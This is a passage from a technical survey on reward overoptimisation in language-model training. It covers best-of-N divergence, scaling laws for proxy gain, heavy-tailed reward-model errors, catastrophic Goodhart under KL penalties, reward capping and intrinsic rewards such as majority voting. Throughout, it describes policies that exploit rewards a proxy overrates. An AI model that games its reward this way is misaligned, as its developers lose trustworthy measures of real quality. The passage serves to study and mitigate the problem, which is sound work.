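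Both curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. On a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", best-of-1,000 selected a description of a tornado, and best-of-30,000 selected a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so gold reward is also only an approximation of what people want.

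Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly weakened the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They improved with four times as much data but not with four passes over the same data. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

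### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N has a divergence that a developer can calculate without training anything. If no two outputs have the same proxy score, the selected output's percentile u in the proxy ranking has density Nu^{N−1}. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is 1.84 nats at N = 16, 5.91 at N = 1,000 and 8.01 at N = 8,192. The curves depend on its square root, d, so going from 16 samples to 1,000 multiplies d by only 1.8.

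Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the formula for best-of-n divergence is an upper bound when outputs can tie. The gap can be large for a pass/fail checker. If half of the policy's outputs pass, best-of-1,000 picks a random passing output, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

Developers can't carry a KL limit over from one method to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward peaked and declined at far higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and then reached a higher peak gold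 reward.

Distance from the starting policy also can't show, on its own, whether a policy is at risk of degrading. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which is safe to optimise at any distance. Conversely, a small move can be harmful if it concentrates probability on an exploit that the starting policy already produces fairly often.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

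The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for a proxy trained on M comparisons and optimised with a KL budget of K. In this law, the achievable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K.

Their theoretical model has a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. After seeing M comparisons, a policy picks a relevant response while staying within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain Δ over μ satisfies

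$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K holds because the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K + ln E[e^f], where E is the expectation under the reference policy. Under the reference policy, the chosen reward R is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so setting f = t(R − μ) for a positive number t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

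M limits the expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A policy can get close to this bound if every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses is compared, which ranks the whole set. The policy then draws about e^K relevant responses from the set at random and picks the highest-ranked. This gains about σ√(2K) until the set runs out of relevant responses. The set has √(2M) members instead of 2M, which roughly halves the logarithm, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2. Random errors in the comparisons change the constants but not the form of the law.

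Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they found the best N up to 8,192 for each proxy and recorded the gold gain at that N. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

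The returns clearly diminish, but the results for the smallest proxies don't show whether returns follow √(log M) or log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted those results slightly better. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. One mismatch with the theory is that every response in the test was new to the proxy. The gains therefore depended on generalisation, which the theoretical model represents only by letting prompts share responses.

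Under this law, large gains require enormous amounts of extra data. Doubling √(log M) requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain needs a trillion. Strictly, the fourth power applies to pM. If p is 1% and 10,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain needs about 10 billion. This is far fewer than the 10¹⁶ obtained by raising M itself to the fourth power, but still too many to collect. The experimental fits include a free intercept, so they support the shape of the curve but don't test this exponent directly.

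The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many samples. Developers can use this to scale a budget that already works, but not to choose an initial one, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

### Why a ceiling is not a fall

The square-root law describes the best achievable gain, so its curve levels off and never falls. The proxy causes the decline in the measured curves.

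In the second half of their proof, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals each response's expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy that chooses using only the prompt and the comparisons, the average proxy reward then equals the average true reward. Raising one raises the other equally, so overoptimisation can't occur on average, although a particular dataset can still mislead. True reward can decline systematically only if the proxy is miscalibrated, meaning that its scores differ from the expected true reward given the evidence.

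Noise in the proxy doesn't cause a decline in true reward if it affects all outputs equally, but it can if some outputs get more noise than others. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the noise are normal and independent, the expected increase in true reward is a fixed fraction of any increase in proxy reward, so both keep rising. Suppose instead that true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds noise with variance 0.25 to familiar outputs but variance 9 to the 1% of outputs that are unfamiliar. A familiar output with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1.6. An unfamiliar output with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of only 0.3, but best-of-N selects it because its score is higher.

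| N | True reward, raw scores | True reward, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Calibration multiplies the score of each familiar output by 0.8 and the score of each unfamiliar one by 0.1. This adds no new information about any output, but it turns the fall into a steady rise. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few outputs get enormous undeserved scores, are a more extreme version of the same problem.

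Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curve shapes for the true reward under best-of-N: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall. The shape depends on how the average true reward changes with an output's proxy percentile, particularly whether it is rising or falling at the bottom and top of the ranking. Curves with more than one turning point, as in the earlier example with output D, fit none of the four.

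Their condition at the bottom of the ranking describes N close to 0, but best-of-N starts at N = 1. A more useful test is the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile, because going from one sample to two changes the mean true reward by exactly twice that covariance. As N grows, the mean approaches the true reward of the outputs the proxy scores highest, however well the proxy ranks the rest. For example, if the average true reward at percentile u is u − 0.5u²⁰, true reward decreases with percentile only within the top 11% of outputs, yet the mean true reward from best-of-N still peaks at N = 8.

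### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference methods train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose implicit reward for an output is β times the log of the ratio between the new policy's probability of producing it and the reference policy's. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

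As divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with loose KL limits often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. Correcting for the methods' bias towards longer answers didn't remove the decline.

Preference pairs contain no direct information about outputs outside the dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy underdetermined. If one labeller prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor relative to the reference policy, even if it puts nearly all its probability on a third answer that nobody has rated.

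Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was consistently related to the win rate, so these statistics were little help in choosing a checkpoint. Finishing the epoch, or waiting for the loss to flatten, is therefore a poor stopping rule for these methods.

### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why further training on a proxy reward can start to lower the true reward. The paper represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, after which the policy can only move along that face. The true reward can rise before the policy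 reaches the face and fall afterwards.

Suppose a model has three equally likely outputs with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2. Steepest ascent on the proxy reward initially moves probability from the first output to the other two, and the average true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Once the first output has no probability left, training can only move probability from the second output to the third, and the average true reward falls back to 0.50.

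Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true reward directions. The developer stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction has a proxy gain proportional to cos φ. The true reward's direction may be another θ away, so the step could lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. In the example, θ is 39° and sin θ is 0.63. On the second stretch, the proxy gain per unit of distance is only 0.16 times its greatest possible value, so the developer stops training at the corner.

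In a large set of small simulated environments such as grid worlds, the true reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of runs, and the rule prevented all of these falls. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ might fall.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model because the angle θ gives every output equal weight, however rare. In the earlier A/B/C example, the two rewards are 131° apart, although their correlation under the starting policy is 0.73. A correlation measured on sampled outputs therefore can't be used to calculate θ. A shrinking proxy gain per unit of distance is still a reasonable signal to collect more labels.

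### Penalties, ensembles and pessimism

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. In an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best KL penalty did far better than no penalty. The two results are consistent if the unpenalised run went past its peak. A penalty is still convenient, because a run that settles at a fixed distance doesn't have to be stopped at exactly the right step.

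An ensemble consists of several reward models, and the developer optimises their average, their minimum or another score that falls when they disagree. This makes the proxy better calibrated if the models disagree most on unfamiliar outputs. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles mitigated overoptimisation. The title of the Eisenstein study says that ensembles "do not eliminate" reward hacking. Models trained on the same preferences can make the same mistake, which the developer can't detect by looking for disagreement.

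Pessimistic selection deliberately holds back from outputs that the proxy may have overrated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, began by bounding how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs, and C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy from the starting policy. The first term shrinks as N grows because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by N. With an error of 0.1, the second term reaches 1 at N = 100, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct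 problems in which the shortfall itself grows with √N.

Huang and colleagues' alternative chooses outputs with probability proportional to how far the proxy score exceeds a threshold, and ignores outputs below it. This rule is exactly optimal under a chi-squared penalty. An output's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, and the penalty's strength, which is set separately, limits how much more likely any output can become. Taking more samples then doesn't weaken the performance guarantee, although actual performance can still fall if it started above the guaranteed level. They cite a proof that a KL penalty of any strength can fail to achieve the same guarantee.

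In tests at N = 8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the weakest reward model made best-of-N 5.6% worse than the untouched policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pessimistic selection was 0.9% better than the untouched policy, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant either, and these figures use the best penalty strength for each case. Pessimism seems to protect well against a bad proxy, but it can't add information that the proxy lacks. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a more recent paper on pessimistic best-of-N, also found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell under several reward models.

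Picking at random among high scorers is a simpler hedge. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. The better settings raised safe task completion by 8 to 9 points over the unsteered policy, but most of the gain disappeared when selection only weakly favoured high scores. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of checker error. The paper describes the benefit as modest.

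### Choosing a stopping point with few labels

With about 200 trusted labels, a developer can estimate the whole best-of-N curve before training starts. The method below needs a proxy with graded scores, because a pass/fail checker produces too many ties to rank outputs.

1. Sample 200 outputs for each of 200 prompts from the starting policy, score them all with the proxy, and rank them within each prompt.
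2. Get a true label for one output per prompt, taking 40 from each of five bands of the ranking.
3. Average the labels in each band. Best-of-N picks from a band between percentiles a and b with probability b^N − a^N, so weighting the five averages by these probabilities gives an estimate for any N.

Here is an example with invented labels.

| Band of the proxy ranking | Mean true reward | Weight at N = 1 | Weight at N = 10 | Weight at N = 64 |
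|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50–80% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 80–95% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 95–99% | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Top 1% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| **Estimated true reward** | | **0.40** | **0.54** | **0.46** |

The estimate peaks at N = 10, but at N = 6 it is 0.011 lower, with a standard error of about 0.014 on the difference. These labels are not enough to distinguish the two, so the smaller N is the better choice. Estimates for N much above 100 depend on differences within the top 1%, which we can't measure with this sample.

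For a reinforcement learning run, the developer should record the mean proxy score that best-of-6 achieves on the pool and train until the policy reaches it. The divergence of best-of-6, 0.96 nats, would be a poor target because the two methods reach the same proxy score at very different divergences. The match between the two methods on proxy score comes from one set of experiments, so the developer should treat this point as the first place to check, not as a final answer.

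At that point the developer labels fresh outputs from the trained and starting policies on the same held-out prompts. If the true reward has risen and its within-prompt covariance with the proxy is still clearly positive, a little more training is reasonable. If either is in doubt, the developer keeps the last checkpoint with a clear gain, since the fitted curves suggest that stopping early sacrifices little true reward. Even if the loop resets its reference policy between rounds, the relevant distance is still from the original policy.

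Fitting the reinforcement learning formula to only a couple of early checkpoints saves labels but gives an unreliable estimate of the peak. Suppose the measured gains are 0.40 at d = 2 and 0.54 at d = 3. The estimated peak is then at d = 42. If the second gain were 0.50, a difference well within the error of a small labelled sample, the estimate would move to d = 8.

Without true labels, a developer can't locate the peak in true reward, because the proxy reward keeps rising after it just as it did before. The square-root law still gives a rough upper limit. For a proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons, the bound on the gain stops growing at ln(4,001), or 8.3 nats, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. A miscalibrated proxy can start doing harm long before that point.

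## Allowing for rare outputs that the proxy badly overrates

A developer who chooses a stopping point from 200 labels sees very few of the outputs that hard selection eventually favours. Knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't solve this problem, because two proxies with the same correlation can behave in opposite ways at the highest scores.

### Same correlation, different ending

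Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed, and the developer keeps only the top share α of outputs by proxy score. The average true reward then rises by

$$\rho\; i(\alpha)\;\sigma_R$$

where ρ is the correlation and σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward. The selection intensity i(α) is the average of the top share α of a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.755 for the top 10%, 2.665 for the top 1% and 3.367 for the top 0.1%.

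A second proxy equals the true reward on 999 of every 1,000 outputs. On the remaining one, it adds a bonus of between 20 and 43 standard deviations, regardless of the output's quality. Like the first proxy, it has a correlation of 0.70 with the true reward.

| Outputs kept | Gain with normal errors | Gain with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.23 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.87 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.36 | 0.00 |

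With normally distributed errors, stronger selection keeps improving the outputs. The proxy that gives rare outputs a large bonus does better at first, because it ranks nearly every output perfectly. But in the top 0.1%, only outputs with the bonus remain, and on average they are no better than unselected ones.

The difference lies in the tail of the error, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. As errors get larger, their probability falls at least exponentially if the tail is light, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy. A normal error has a light tail, so an error above 6 standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one above 3. If the chance of an error above x is instead proportional to 1/x³, a power law, doubling x always makes the error only 8 times rarer. With a heavy tail like this, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error.

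### Power-law errors and a cautious rule

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent error. The true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error's density is proportional to x^{−β}. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average true reward of the selected outputs rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without selection. Among these outputs, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward becomes negative.

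To see why, consider an output with true reward g that passes a high threshold m. It needs an error of at least m − g, and a power-law error tends to overshoot in proportion to the size required. The average score of such outputs is

$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

With β = 4 and m = 3, the outputs that pass have an average proxy score of 4.5 if they are worthless and 4.0 if they are perfect. If the error is exponential instead, passing outputs exceed the threshold by the same amount on average whatever g is, so the true reward levels off instead of falling.

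El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb, which is to select no smaller a share than

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula allows selecting as narrowly as about the top 48% (the paper gives 49%), and at 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.7 the formula gives more than 100%, so it allows no selection, although with normal errors even selecting the top 0.1% was a good choice.

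The rule assumes that the error follows a power law and is independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no comparably heavy tail. If the true reward has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mostly from excellent outputs, and the proxy becomes more reliable at high scores.

Even where these assumptions hold, the rule gives only an order of magnitude. With β = 4 and a correlation of 0.99, direct calculation gives an average true reward of 0.92 for the top 14% of outputs. The average peaks at 0.96 near the top 4%, and is still 0.94 for the top 1% and 0.84 for the top 0.1%. A developer who stopped at 14% would give up about 0.04 of true reward without avoiding any harm.

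### When the error depends on quality

In practice, a proxy may make larger mistakes on bad outputs than on good ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this and distinguishes four outcomes of extreme selection.

| Outcome | Average true reward | Correlation among selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum | Stays positive |
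| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for a high threshold m the average true reward of the selected outputs is close to

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator is the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume a > b, which guarantees that the covariance is positive. Without that assumption, the result can reverse. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25m. But the correlation is then negative from the start, so a developer could detect the problem in an ordinary sample.

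If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal with an overall correlation of 0.7, their correlation within the top 1% of proxy scores is only 0.29, yet tighter selection still raises the true reward on average. A weak correlation among high scorers therefore doesn't by itself show that selection has gone too far.

The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example. The true reward has a minimum of 0, worse outputs tend to receive larger errors, and the errors across all outputs follow a power law. As the threshold m rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls to 0 in proportion to 1/m^{β−1}. Doubling a high threshold cuts this average to a quarter if β = 3 and to a sixteenth if β = 5. The average falls faster with the larger β, even though the tail is thinner, because in this construction a thinner tail makes a large error stronger evidence of a bad output.

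Light tails don't guarantee safety either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores in which correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ_w. Best-of-N then improves at first and later degrades. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

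$$N^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the turn comes at about 3,000 samples. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers this to about 7. The formula gives only the rough scale of the turn, not the exact best N.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

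Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. For any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit.

The construction makes a few extreme outputs slightly more common by giving outputs that score above a high threshold t a total probability of 10/t. It leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare the extreme outputs were.

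| Score t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if the old probability was e^{−t} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero while the gain in proxy reward remains. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the policy's outputs are the same as before.

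Strengthening the penalty doesn't solve the problem. The penalised optimum weights each output by e^{P/β}, where β is now the penalty coefficient, and under a heavy tail the average of that factor is infinite for every β. Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead would exclude this policy, because that divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 in the power-law case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related guarantee for Rényi divergences, a family that includes the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared. Limiting one of these keeps the reward finite in cases where a KL limit does not.

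The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and an unbounded true reward are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an optimiser to search for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

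These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they cover only two models, and the search could have missed better exploits. Yet Gao and colleagues' experiments still showed overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reward-model errors depend on the true reward, which violates an assumption of the reassuring theorem.

### Proxies that leave something out

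A proxy can also fail without any random error, by omitting something the developer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

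Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two values at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises them, the other two fall, and the total reaches 20 when all four equal 5. Further optimisation takes revenue and engagement to 7.07 and the other two to 0, and the total falls to 14.1.

They prove that such losses can be unlimited if pushing any attribute far enough makes the state impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true reward below any chosen level, whatever the algorithm. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every proxy gain is a real gain. The developer can also revise the proxy whenever a different attribute becomes the most valuable to improve. In the example,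 the developer would revise it when all four values reach 5.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend this worry to capable agents with a vast range of possible outcomes. The true reward in their model lies between −1 and 1, so the danger doesn't come from unlimited losses. An agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the result is to be safe:

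$$\text{bits}\ \ge\ \frac{D(s\,\|\,u)}{q}$$

Here s is the lowest acceptable average reward, and u is the average from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and u. The number q is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. Small values of q raise the requirement because the proxy must identify many safe alternatives in case the preferred ones turn out to be impossible.

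With s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and q = one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. If q is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.3 billion. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether this requirement is prohibitive.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one tells you nothing about similar ones. Reward models are useful because they generalise, so this assumption fits them badly. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement would remain huge. They also prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy with very little information still beats an uninformed policy if the optimisation pressure is low enough.

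Some losses in such a model are not catastrophes. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same researchers use what would have happened without the agent as a baseline. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline. They measure catastrophe by how far performance drops from the baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

### Does it help that real rewards are bounded?

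Nothing in a real training run is infinite, which is one objection to the heavy-tail results. A correct answer is worth at most 1, and a model with a limited output length has a finite number of possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues accept that a finite set can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. The proxy with rare bonuses shows how little the formal limit matters, since its errors never exceed 43.

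A bound on the true reward does not by itself prevent best-of-N from failing. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to a bounded true reward under best-of-N as N grows. With independent normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off between the average and the maximum, and with power-law errors it returns to the average. If the errors are normal but largest on bad outputs, best-of-N can do worse than random selection.

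In Gui and colleagues' simulations, the error's tail determined whether the true reward eventually fell, while the correlation affected how soon. The fall can occur beyond any practical budget. For example, with a Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, the true reward was still rising at N = 512.

Their results on real outputs are fairly encouraging. They tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Declines caused by the highest scores were rare and occurred only in programming. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, the clearest failure came when a reward model saw the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6 points by N = 256. But a fault confined to the top 0.1% of outputs has little effect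 until N approaches 1,000, so neither test could rule out such a fault.

### Inspecting the top scores

To examine the tail directly, the developer can rank 200 outputs for each of 100 prompts by proxy score, as in the best-of-N estimate, but use most of the labels on the very highest-ranked outputs.

1. Label the top two outputs for every prompt, plus one random output per prompt for comparison.
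2. Subtract the average true reward of the random outputs from that of the top ones. A negative difference means that the proxy's favourites are worse than an unselected output.
3. Look for a feature that the bad top outputs share, as in the audit of a pass/fail checker.

Gui and colleagues used a similar difference to decide when to cap N. They chose the cap on half of the data and tested it on the other half to avoid reacting to chance. The difference reliably predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well.

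They also suggest plotting, for each score, the logarithm of the share of wrong outputs that score above it. The curve keeps getting steeper if the errors are normal, approaches a straight line if they are exponential, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed.

Even if all 200 top outputs are good, about 1.5% of outputs at that level could still be bad, and the sample can miss rare exploits entirely. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But training makes high-scoring exploits more common, so inspecting fresh outputs each round gives a better chance of catching them.

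### Capping the reward

A cap on the proxy reward removes the extra credit for extreme scores. In the earlier example of a proxy with rare bonuses, a cap makes all scores above it equal, and we choose at random among the tied outputs.

| Cap, in standard deviations | Average true reward of the tied outputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 2.5 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

Without a cap, the top 0.1% of outputs averaged 0. With a cap of 2.5, good outputs far outnumbered overrated ones among those tied at the cap. With a cap of 4, hardly any outputs were good enough to reach it, so most of those tied there were overrated. A sensible cap is therefore a score that outputs labelled good reach fairly often.

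*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lowering the maximum reward reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning, much as a KL penalty ten times stronger did. It also recommends rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, like a sigmoid curve.

This smooth curve doesn't help best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, because the curve leaves that order unchanged. A hard cap does help, because it creates ties among the highest scores. With either method, the developer has to limit each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the *average* reward, while keeping a KL penalty, makes the rare-exploit policy nearly optimal.

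Capping is a poor choice when extreme true rewards matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward is capped.

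## Using the model's own confidence or agreement as the reward

An *intrinsic reward* is computed only from the model's own outputs and probabilities, whereas the proxies described so far all draw on something external, such as a test suite, an answer key or human preferences. Intrinsic rewards can be used on questions with no known answer and need little computation beyond the sampling. But they measure how likely the model is to give an answer, which tracks correctness only where the model's most likely answers tend to be right.

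### Rewards from votes and from probabilities

*TTRL* rewards an output if it matches the model's most common answer to the question. The researchers trained on each benchmark's own questions without using the true answers. For each question, they found the most common answer among 64 outputs and updated the model on 32 of those outputs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it nearly matched a run trained on the true answers to the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

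At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels chosen by vote were correct, yet 92% of outputs got the same reward that a true label would have given them. When the label is wrong, a wrong output still correctly earns 0 unless it matches that label. Most didn't match, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of outputs. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit" and counts it among the main reasons the method works. Even with 92% of rewards correct, a wrong label acts like the wrong answer keys described earlier, so training on that question favours the wrong answer.

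Other intrinsic rewards are computed directly from the model's probabilities, without a vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four of these rewards, tuning each one separately.

| Reward | What it measures | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer is the most common one | Slow decline |
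| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | How little the next-token probabilities are spread out, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

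The last two rows follow from arithmetic. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token output 0.00003, so rewarding the product of the token probabilities favours short answers. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that bias but rewards padding. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average log-probability of −0.69, and adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.08.

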